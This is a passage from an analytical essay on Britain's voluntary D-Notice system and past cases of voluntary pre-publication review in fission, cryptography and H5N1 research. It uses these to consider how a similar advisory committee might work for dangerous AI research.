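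A case from the Committee's April 2023 minutes, which Klarenberg and Evans quote, fits the inequality fairly well. A journalist agreed not to report on a British Army unit that was about to deploy overseas, even though he argued that the British presence was widely known in the country concerned and that open sources proved it. If he was right, *q* was close to 1 and his silence prevented very little harm. Perhaps he valued the relationship or didn't think the story was worth a dispute. The unit's departure may also still have been secret even though the wider British presence was not. The quoted minutes don't show which of these explanations is correct.

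The inequality treats *G* as fixed, but *G* may change when a rival is about to publish. It may fall because the story would no longer be exclusive, or rise because editors don't like to be the only ones without a detail that everyone else has printed. Editors on deadline also don't make this calculation. Many probably follow the advice out of habit, and the inequality suggests only when they are likely to break that habit.

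### How many editors comply?

People now cite 90% as the system's success rate. The figure comes from the Australian files, but it refers to at least two different things in reports on those files.

Klarenberg and Evans open their article by saying that the Committee boasted of a "90% + success rate" in enforcing the official line. They later quote a report of Dodds telling the Australians that about 90% of the British media "view the DSMA System positively". That figure measures opinion, not compliance, since editors can approve of the system without using it or take its advice despite disliking it. In Declassified Australia, one of the same two journalists writes that the Committee estimates that 90% of the media comply with its notices. Even that could mean 90% of outlets or 90% of decisions, and those figures would differ if a few large newsrooms account for most of the requests.

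The Grayzone's article also calls D-Notices "gag-orders", although they bind nobody, and takes the phrase "apologies received" in the Committee's minutes as evidence that journalists had been confessing their offences. In British minutes, the phrase means that somebody could not attend the meeting. These mistakes do not cast doubt on the files themselves, which were released only after an order from Australia's Information Commissioner, but they are a reason to trust the quoted documents more than the article's description of them.

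Another statement in the files is vaguer but more useful, because it concerns what happens after the Secretary has given advice. The Australians asked Dodds whether journalists ever publish against his advice, and he wrote, "Yes but very rarely". This is the Secretary's assessment of his own work, and he gave no count. He added that the exceptions tended to come from outside the mainstream media, and named Declassified UK, an investigative website. The inequality would predict this, since such outlets have fewer official contacts to lose, but they may also disagree with the Ministry of Defence about what is harmful.

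Even if Dodds is right that nine in ten editors who receive advice follow it, we would still know little about editors who never ask. Imagine that British outlets prepare 200 stories a year containing details that the notices cover. Editors ring the Secretary about 40 of them and follow his advice on 36, so compliance is 90%. That rate stays the same whatever happens to the other 160 stories. If they all appear with the dangerous details included, the system protects 36 of the 200 stories, or 18%. If their editors all read the notices and take the details out unprompted, it protects 196, or 98%.

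Editors who call the Secretary for advice are probably already willing to change the story, since those determined to print a sensitive detail have little reason to call. If most callers follow the advice, that may therefore reflect who calls more than how persuasive the Secretary is.

One published figure does try to account for stories that are never submitted. Klarenberg and Evans cite Ian Cobain's 2016 book *The History Thieves* for the claim that journalists submit 80–90% of the stories they think could interest the Committee. If reliable, the figure would fill much of the gap, but it covers only stories that journalists recognised might be sensitive, and the system exists largely for journalists who don't recognise this. It is also hard to see how anyone could count the stories that journalists chose not to submit.

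The letters that the Secretary sends after a breach also give some indication of how often editors comply. Between 1997 and 2008 he wrote about 30 letters, or two to three a year, to editors he judged had breached the guidelines. This is a small number for the whole British press, and it includes editors who never asked for advice, whom the 90% figure may leave out. However, it counts only breaches that the Secretary noticed and thought worth a letter, and the period ended before social media became a main source of news. The DSMA Committee says that the system "has never been wholly effective" and that some small organisations have never followed its guidance.

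Showing that the advice caused an omission is even harder. ScheerPost (2023) quotes a deputy secretary who said that some of the material kept out of the media that winter was the most sensitive he had seen in the job. The article raises the possibility that he meant The Grayzone's own reports on Britain's part in the war in Ukraine, which British media had not taken up. But British newspapers may have ignored those reports for other reasons, such as a low opinion of The Grayzone, and the lack of coverage alone doesn't show which reason applied.

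The evidence probably supports the conclusion that established British newsrooms usually take the advice they ask for and rarely reject it openly. Nobody knows what share of all sensitive stories the system affects, and the Committee is unlikely to be able to find out.

### Is it collusion?

Some journalists think the arrangement is improper, however well it works. In the late 1970s Duncan Campbell wrote a series of articles in the New Statesman revealing classified information, some of it about intelligence services whose existence the government did not yet admit. Other editors were unsure whether the relevant D-Notices still applied, and in February 1980 the Secretary wrote to all of them to confirm that the notices did. When a parliamentary committee examined the system that year, the New Statesman was among a minority of publications arguing that taking part compromised press freedom.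 Klarenberg and Evans go further, arguing that the system turns reporters into clients of the state who protect its secrets in exchange for access.

Some of the system's history supports its critics. Officials and newspaper owners kept the system secret from the public for nearly half a century, until the prime minister had to acknowledge it in Parliament in 1961. Norton-Taylor pointed out that even the official history was published with five chapters removed. In October 2023, the Secretary wrote to editors about reports that special forces had deployed to Cyprus and, according to Declassified Australia, warned that publishing such information "contravenes the DSMA notice code". That is odd wording for advice that anyone may ignore. The files also record that the Ministry of Defence press office sees the Secretary as a "brother-in-arms", though the media side helped choose him and surely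 did not want him to be that close to the ministry.

Defenders reply that editors routinely leave things out after considering whether a story will hurt an innocent person or offend readers. The DSMA Committee presents the notices as help with one more judgement of that kind. Simon Bucks, a former vice-chair from the media side, wrote in 2015 of a "collaborative spirit" that had worked for a century. Wilkinson, more bluntly, accepts the critics' word but insists that the practice is voluntary, calling the system "officially informed but voluntary self-censorship".

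The defenders have the better case on individual decisions. An editor who removes an agent's name after hearing why publishing it is dangerous has not colluded, and would probably have done the same if a colleague had spotted the problem. The charge of collusion is more convincing about the relationship as a whole. A reporter who depends on the same officials for next month's stories may give way on a doubtful request, perhaps without noticing that access was the reason. The rule against protecting officials from embarrassment is meant to prevent the worst of this, but it works only if the Secretary applies it and editors object when he doesn't.

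Outsiders have almost no way to check what the committee's advice keeps out of print. Readers can't tell that an article is missing a detail, let alone whether that detail was a soldier's address or evidence of a blunder. Publishing every exchange between journalists and the committee would answer the critics, but it would also end the confidentiality that makes journalists willing to ask for advice.

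## When has the D-Notice system been ignored or bypassed?

The D-Notice system's failures are better documented than its successes, because failures tend to end up in newspapers, Parliament or court, while the public usually doesn't see the successes. The failures also help explain why editors comply, because in each case a different reason for complying was weak or missing.

### A prime minister alleges a breach

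On 21 February 1967 Chapman Pincher reported in the Daily Express that the Post Office and commercial cable companies were regularly letting the security authorities see thousands of private cables and telegrams leaving Britain. That afternoon the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the House of Commons that the story was "sensationalised and inaccurate" and accused the newspaper of "a clear breach of two D-notices" after repeated warnings.

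Pincher replied in the next morning's paper that the Committee's Secretary, Colonel Lohan, had heard Wilson's statement and afterwards confirmed to Pincher that the two notices did not apply to the story. Lohan had still urged Pincher not to run it. A Secretary may think a story unwise even though no notice covers it, and an editor who then publishes has not breached anything. Wilson ignored this distinction when he repeated the accusation two days later, and he pointed out that the Daily Mail had not published a similar story.

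Wilson also said the Committee was looking into the matter. Most of its members came from the press, and they did not want to judge another newspaper. Lee Howard, the editor of the Daily Mirror, resigned from the Committee, saying it would be a "gross abuse" to ask its members whether a story should have been censored. Wilson then conceded an inquiry by privy counsellors, who are senior advisers to the monarch. They found against the government, which refused to accept their findings on the article. The press was outraged, and Lohan resigned.

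The Express had rejected the Secretary's opinion, as it was free to do, but the prime minister treated this as breaking a rule. Editors can trust voluntary advice only if ministers also accept that it is voluntary. The affair also supports the government's later argument against making the Committee an arbitration body, since the Committee's own press members refused to arbitrate. Scientists from one AI company would probably be just as reluctant to rule on a rival's paper, and the rival would be unlikely to accept the ruling.

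The Committee switched to standing notices in 1971, though it is unclear how much the affair contributed. The change made it harder for a minister to claim a "clear breach", because standing notices give general guidance that editors are supposed to discuss with the Secretary. But ministers still talked about D-Notices as if they were orders. In October 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, warned newspapers that they might face injunctions, D-Notices or "tougher measures" if they kept publishing Edward Snowden's documents.

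### Snowden and the risk of asking

The Guardian had begun publishing stories from those documents in June 2013 without consulting the Committee. Dodds told Allison that the media organisations involved first got in touch about two weeks later, and that after that there was "very good consultation indeed".

Dodds did not explain the delay, but fear of an injunction is the most likely reason. Rusbridger later described how officials were ready to try to stop publication, and a call to the Secretary could have alerted them before anything was published. The Guardian also believed that the public ought to know about mass surveillance, but the Secretary does not consider the public interest when he gives advice.

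The holding-back condition describes an editor who already has the advice. An editor deciding whether to ask for it must also consider the risk that asking leads to an injunction. If *s* is the chance of that and *V* is the value of everything the injunction would stop, the expected loss from asking is *sV*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good advice is worth 3 to the editor, *s* is 5% and *V* is 100. The expected loss is 5, so the editor publishes without asking. Once the main revelation is out, an injunction can stop only what remains. If that is worth 40, the expected loss falls to 2 and the editor asks for advice.

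This fits what The Guardian did, though its editors may have had other reasons, and it suggests that editors are least likely to consult the Secretary about the biggest stories, where a mistake could do the most damage. The Guardian's editors still held documents containing agents' names, which they did not want to print. An AI company with an unreleased model would have much more to lose than a newspaper with a front-page story, so even a small risk that consultation would lead to an order might deter it.

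### A name already in an American newspaper

In January 2017 the Committee advised British journalists not to name the author of a dossier alleging that Donald Trump's presidential campaign had colluded with Russia. He was Christopher Steele, a former officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. BBC News, The Daily Telegraph and The Guardian named him anyway.

The Wall Street Journal had named him first, so British editors could no longer keep the name secret by withholding it. Under the public-domain test, the Secretary soon had little left to advise on. Whether the three outlets defied the advice depends partly on how widely the name had spread when each published.

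These three are firmly mainstream outlets with plenty of official contacts to lose, although Dodds has said that the rare exceptions to compliance tend to come from outside the mainstream media. The holding-back condition helps explain why they published. Steele's identity was a large part of the news, so *G*, the gain from printing, was high. The chance that someone else would publish, *q*, had reached 1. With the earlier figures for a national paper and an important detail, the left side of the condition falls to 3, while *G* is 6. Editors may also have doubted how much protection Steele was due, since he had left MI6 and worked for a private intelligence firm.

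An AI committee would often face this problem. A researcher in London might agree to leave a method out of a paper, and a group in another country might post the same method that evening. The committee would then need to tell the London researcher promptly that the advice no longer applied. Otherwise the researcher would lose credit for the discovery without making the public any safer.

### Publishers without an editor

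The Secretary could have phoned the newsrooms that named Steele, but social media companies are harder to advise. Dodds has tried to bring several of them into the system. He told Allison that they understood how it worked and did not dismiss him out of hand, but that "it never got movement further up the chain". Klarenberg and Evans report from the Australian files that the Committee wanted to engage with the "tech giants", which suggests that it remained interested.

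Unlike newspapers, the companies say they have no editorial function and only pass on what other people post, which helps them avoid liability for it. Dodds finds this claim "a little disingenuous", but taking advice on what to publish would weaken it, so the companies have a reason to stay out of the system.

The system is also hard to apply to social media in practice. A newspaper editor reviews a reporter's draft before printing it, so the Secretary can give advice before publication. On a social media site, the user posts first and the company finds out later, if at all. The Secretary could ask only for the post to be removed, after people had seen and copied it. A removal request from a committee that includes officials would also look much more like censorship than a quiet conversation about a draft.

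Some social networks have no company to approach. Mastodon is made up of many separately run servers, and Dodds said he would have to speak to all of them. Foreign broadcasters such as CNN and Al Jazeera have editors, but they are outside the Committee's remit even when their audience is British.

An outsider can also make the Committee's request public. In November 2010 the Committee contacted British editors shortly before WikiLeaks released a large set of American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said on Twitter that the British government had issued a D-Notice asking editors to brief it on upcoming stories. Simon Bucks, then the Committee's vice-chair, called this inaccurate, but news of the approach to editors had already spread around the world.

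AI research has all these kinds of publisher. A frontier lab resembles a newspaper, because somebody there decides whether to release a model or a paper. Sites that host preprints and open-weight models are closer to social media companies, since most of the material comes from other people. Once users have copied a model onto thousands of their own machines, the committee has no single publisher to contact, as with Mastodon.

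### How Australia forgot its notices

Australia's D-Notice system began in 1952 and ended without a quarrel. At its first meeting, the Defence, Press and Broadcasting Committee issued eight notices on subjects such as atomic tests in Australia, official ciphers and the number of Centurion tanks. By 1982 there were four notices, one of which still covered the whereabouts of Vladimir and Evdokia Petrov, Soviet officials who had defected in 1954.

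Australia's D-Notice committee has not met since 1982, although nobody formally abolished the system. In 1995, a commission of inquiry into the Australian Secret Intelligence Service reported that newspapers had admitted, when the notices were drawn to their attention in 1993 and 1994, that they had not known the system was still operating.

These editors no longer knew the advice existed, because no committee was meeting to remind them. The end of the Cold War probably made it easier to let the meetings lapse. Reporters and editors move on, and their successors have to learn whom to call and why they can trust that person. Britain has kept its system going with regular meetings and a full-time Secretary, but even there nobody asked for advice on cyber matters in the year to April 2026. An AI committee that went a few years without a serious case could easily be forgotten too.

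The Australian government tried to start again in November 2010, when the attorney-general, Robert McClelland, wrote to the heads of media organisations proposing a similar system. The proposal seems to have failed, because twelve years later Australian officials were asking Dodds how the British system worked. In 2014 the government proposed criminal penalties for journalists who revealed details of intelligence operations. British editors had accepted voluntary advice in 1912 partly to avoid a law of that kind. Australian editors would now get less in return for accepting advice, because they would be subject to the law as well.

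According to Klarenberg and Evans, officials from several Australian departments recently attended a number of meetings with the British Committee, which also answered their questions about how the system works in practice. Australian authorities then resisted releasing the records for more than five months. Some Australian journalists, including Peter Greste, want such a committee, but officials who plan one in secret will find it harder to persuade the rest.

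### The Afghan order

In August 2023 journalists agreed to hold back a story about leaked data on Afghans who had applied to come to Britain, but the government still went to court. The data leaked in February 2022, but the Ministry of Defence learned of it only in mid-August 2023, after someone posted about it on Facebook. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Williams of the Daily Mail was the first journalist to contact the government about it, on 17 August.

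The Secretary played a small part. In the Mail's version, reported in the news explainer *What are superinjunctions and why was one imposed in Afghan case?*, the Committee became involved after the reporter's approach and the newspaper agreed not to publish. This fits the Secretary's assurance to the DSMA Committee that his office only gave advice.

It is less clear how much his advice mattered. The two media organisations that knew at this stage were Associated Newspapers, which owns the Mail, and the radio company Global. Chamberlain (2025), in *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, wrote that the government explained to both what damage publication could do, and that they agreed not to publish. With so many lives apparently at risk, the journalists may have needed little persuading.

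In January 2026 Ben Wallace, the defence secretary at the time of the discovery, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the main options had been no injunction, an advisory D-Notice, or an injunction with or without a time limit (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He chose a time-limited injunction, to last while the ministry worked out how many people were in danger, and told his officials that "we are not covering up our mistakes". He also said that most journalists do not want to put people at risk and that officials could simply ring one up and ask.

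The government was mainly worried about journalists who had not yet contacted it. Chamberlain explained that other media outlets might obtain the material, and that the government wanted an order ready to serve on them without delay. The order was meant as a backup to voluntary restraint, and the government did not intend to use it against people who were already cooperating. In *Secretary of State for Defence*, the ruling that granted the injunction, Knowles (2025) recorded that the ministry proposed to serve the order only where cooperation could not immediately resolve a specific threat of publication.

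A confidential letter to all editors would have reached those journalists, but in this case it could have been disastrous. The ministry believed that if the Taliban learned the dataset existed, they would very probably be able to get a copy. A letter asking every editor in the country not to mention the leak would have revealed it to all of them, and the contents of such letters have leaked before.

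The ministry believed no version of this story was safe, because revealing that the leak existed was itself dangerous. Some AI research may pose the same problem. If a laboratory discovers that a cheap and simple method can produce a dangerous result, the news that it works could prompt others to look for it, even if the paper leaves out every step.

The ministry had asked for an injunction whose existence would be public. Knowles kept the order itself secret too, because he thought the court should take every precaution it could for the people at risk. Chamberlain, who took over the case that autumn, believed it was the first super-injunction granted against the whole world.

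The ministry had expected to need about four months. Its former permanent secretary, also called David Williams, told MPs in April 2026 that he did not think anyone in September 2023 had expected the order still to be in force in the summer of 2025 (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Journalists who had agreed to wait could no longer change their minds. Sam Greenhill, the Mail's chief reporter, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that secrecy had been right at first. Holly Bancroft of The Independent said that reporters joined the court case partly because the government took months to produce a plan that would have helped only 150 people. Meanwhile, reporters could not warn the Afghans they were interviewing that their names might be on the list. If the Secretary's advice had been the only obstacle to publication, an editor could have decided at that point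 that silence was doing more harm than good.

By May 2024 the judge had reached much the same conclusion. Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, found a significant possibility that the Taliban already knew about the dataset. The Facebook post had stayed up for four days in a group of about 1,300 members, and a private warning to five applicants had probably reached at least 65 families. If the Taliban knew, the order was only stopping people from changing their phone numbers or going into hiding. The government also planned not to offer relocation to around 80,000 people, counting relatives, and the order prevented public debate about that. Chamberlain decided to lift the order, but the government won an appeal after giving the appeal judges evidence that the journalists were not allowed to hear. The order lasted another 14 months.

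It is hard to know whether advice alone would have been enough. The Mail voluntarily kept quiet for about two weeks before the order, which is encouraging, but two weeks is a short time. More journalists found out later, and one of them might have published. However, the order also caused serious problems. Markson (2026) reports in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* that MPs blamed "prolonged secrecy", among other things, for turning the breach into a wider failure of governance.

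The restrictions that remain are much narrower. *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026), a High Court order made in July 2026, bars anyone from publishing personal data from the dataset without the consent of the ministry or the person concerned. The press may report the leak itself. These terms are close to what a Secretary would normally recommend, except that a court can enforce them.

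### Which of these failures could a committee prevent?

Good management would prevent some of these failures. An AI committee could put its advice in writing, so that a minister and a researcher could not argue about what the adviser had said, as Wilson and Pincher did. It could also stay in regular contact with laboratories so that they did not forget it existed, as Australian editors forgot their D-Notice system.

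The Guardian's fear that the government would go to court over something it learned from a consultation is harder to remove, because only the government, not the committee, could promise not to do so. After the Afghan case, ministers seem unlikely to make that promise without an exception for threats to life, and the most dangerous AI research would fall within that exception.

No committee could have kept Steele's name secret once an American newspaper had printed it, or advised a website that had no editor. Voluntary advice works only on publishers willing to listen, and it stops being useful when someone else publishes the same thing. British editors in 1912 belonged to a few associations in one country and mostly knew one another. AI researchers are much more scattered, so an AI committee would probably face this problem more often than any of the others.

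## Have scientists accepted voluntary review before publication?

Scientists have sometimes accepted voluntary review, though usually reluctantly and seldom for long. The best-documented cases are nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War, cryptography in the late 1970s and 1980s, and bird flu in 2011 and 2012. These cases resemble AI research more closely than British journalism does, because scientists build careers on publishing first and their colleagues need the details to check the work.

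### Fission and the refusal in Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, more than five years before the discovery that uranium atoms could be split. He had thought of a chain reaction, in which particles released by one atomic nucleus set off the next. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear researchers in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction could not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected he was after money, because he had patented the idea.

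In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that researchers in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium. If each split released enough neutrons, those neutrons could split more uranium and sustain a chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

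On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He said physicists might need to keep some results out of print, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

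Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, both Hungarian refugees, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

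Within about two weeks, Szilard's friends had nearly arranged an international agreement. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. The organisers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

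Joliot's team refused in early April. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks the team might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. The team also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb, and they might not get it if somebody else published first. They doubted, too, that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had also wrongly stated that the Washington group had already announced their result.

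Columbia then released its own papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which then started research programmes.

The holding-back condition helps explain the refusal, because the decision depended heavily on *q*, the chance that someone else would publish. If each rival laboratory independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, *q* is 10% with one rival and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with twenty. Under the earlier invented figures for a publisher with no official contacts or legal risk (h = 6 and G = 3), a laboratory holds back only if *q* is below one half, so it would stay silent with six rivals but publish with seven.

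The French believed that scientists everywhere were racing to do their experiment, but according to Weart, only Columbia was doing one like it. An adviser whom both groups trusted could have told the French that they had one serious competitor, which was willing to wait. If laboratories trusted an AI committee with their unpublished work, it could do the same for those that overestimate how many others are about to publish.

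### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and American physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to arrange secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The only answer came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

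By then Szilard had withheld his own long paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis already in proof. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement that would help anyone choosing materials for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, made the same request. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and chose a material they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

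In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter that settled the matter. Two Berkeley physicists had completed an important step towards a bomb material without seeing the connection, and nobody had thought to withhold their letter. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. D-Notices are meant to prevent this kind of inadvertent disclosure, and a knowledgeable reader would have caught this one.

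Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a group to review papers on fission before publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and one of its committees put him in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him the papers. His group passed them round by post, cleared the harmless ones and let only a limited number of researchers see the others. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

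The government had no part in the plan, so editors and authors could have refused, but within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis".

According to karvind's post *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, which quotes the magazine Physical Review Focus, the paper announcing the discovery of plutonium appeared several months after the bombing of Nagasaki. The work was roughly five years old by then. The physicists had lost control of the decision to publish in 1942, when the army took over the bomb project and official secrecy replaced their arrangement.

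Breit's group could hide the contents of fission papers, but readers who knew the field could still notice that the papers were missing. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, saw that they had disappeared from Western journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

War probably explains more of the committee's success than the size of the field. The field was about as small in April 1939, when Szilard's plan failed, as in June 1940, when Breit's succeeded. Between those dates Germany overran France, and American physicists became much more frightened of what Germany might do with their results. The war had also silenced the foreign laboratories most likely to publish first, so an American who held back had less reason to fear losing the credit. But the field's small size made the plan practical, because Breit could reach the relevant editors by letter and a few colleagues could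 read everything that came in.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful methods of encryption, which the agency feared foreign governments would adopt. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the dispute started. In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, received a letter warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the man had acted on his own. The society held the symposium, although professors presented some of their students' papers so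 that the universities would give the speakers legal backing. The government took no action.

Researchers who wanted to avoid trouble could not easily find out how. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had helped invent a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him. A public list like the five standing notices would have answered at least part of his question.

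The government also used compulsion. George Davida, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and did not explain how to appeal. After protests and press coverage, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

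In 1980 the dispute spread to research funding. The NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would seriously damage national security. It suggested that the two researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, ask the NSA for funding instead. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that this reached the front page of The New York Times. The foundation funded both projects, but Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results for a review of up to 60 days before publication. MIT, Rivest's university, objected that this wording was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

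That year the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

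In 1981 they recommended a trial of a plan in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it requested. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would not have to take part or follow the advice.

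Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued against any restraints, partly because it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for government controls. His own experience with the Patent Office gave him some reason to worry. Researchers may accept an adviser more readily if they know that a refusal won't be used later to argue for a new law.

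By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a large number for a field with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. It found national security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. But these figures have the same weakness as the 90% claimed for D-Notices, because they leave out authors who chose not to send anything.

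The NSA was not satisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through as more companies and researchers entered the field. It also worried that if security review ran at the same time as ordinary review for publication, other people would have copies before the agency had finished reading.

Ralph Merkle's paper on fast ways to encrypt data in software showed that this second worry was reasonable. Xerox, where Merkle was a researcher, submitted the paper to the NSA and agreed when the agency asked it not to publish. But outside reviewers already had copies, and one of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned for private encryption. Gilmore posted it to an online discussion group in 1989, apparently against Merkle's wishes. A conference accepted the paper the following year.

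Xerox had more reason to cooperate than Gilmore did. It was a large company with a government relationship to protect, and it could decide on behalf of its employee. Gilmore had no such relationship and thought the public should have the information. An AI committee might similarly persuade a frontier lab to keep a paper secret, only for an outside reviewer to release it. The committee would therefore need to know who already had the paper before giving its advice.

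The NSA also had a strong interest in the outcome, because good public encryption made its own work harder. It had legitimate concerns, including about codes and machines that stayed in use for decades. But a 1981 report published by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that the growing vulnerability of civilian communications might also threaten national security. Banks and businesses needed the encryption that the NSA wanted to slow down. An intelligence agency advising on AI research would have the same conflict of interest if it wanted to use the software flaws it was asking researchers not to publish.

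The voluntary scheme did not end the dispute. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the NSA's review of material for open meetings among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics. As businesses and internet users came to need encryption, the dispute shifted to export controls and court cases about whether encryption code counted as speech.

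### Two bird flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died by 2012. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done related work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

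The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to read both papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusion without the methods or the specific mutations. According to a statement from *Science* carried by Bionity, the board asked the journal for these cuts on 30 November and confirmed the request in writing the next day. The government made the request public on 20 December. In documents collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

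The government's advice was not binding, and the journals agreed to it only conditionally. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) quotes Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, as saying his response would depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. *Nature*'s editor also wanted researchers to have access. One of Fouchier's colleagues said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, although it thought the advice was wrong.

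The board's chair, Paul Keim, expected the details to come out eventually, but he hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow a wider debate. In January 2012 the researchers and other flu scientists also agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

The plan for restricted access failed within weeks. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and cut versions under tight security and concluded that cutting the papers would not work. Nobody had decided who would qualify for the details, who would approve requests or how to keep the information confidential once laboratories around the world had it. Because the methods were not new, a knowledgeable scientist could also work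 out much of what was missing. Health officials in affected countries needed the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that the group preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay.

The people best placed to prevent a pandemic therefore needed details that could also help someone start one. Defenders against AI-assisted attacks often have the same need. Before a committee advises an AI researcher to cut the method from a paper, it should probably have a way to get that method to the defenders. Some publishers of AI biology papers are now trying this kind of restricted access.

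### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, when it considered revised versions of both papers, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all the members now favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

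The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the mutant viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance of the virus, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance was good enough for the data to help much soon.

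The experts disagreed about a question of fact, even after reading the same paper and questioning its author. A D-Notice Secretary can usually ask a department what harm a detail might do and get one answer, but an AI committee would often get several. It would need to decide in advance whether a two-to-one split among its advisers was enough to ask a researcher to withhold a detail.

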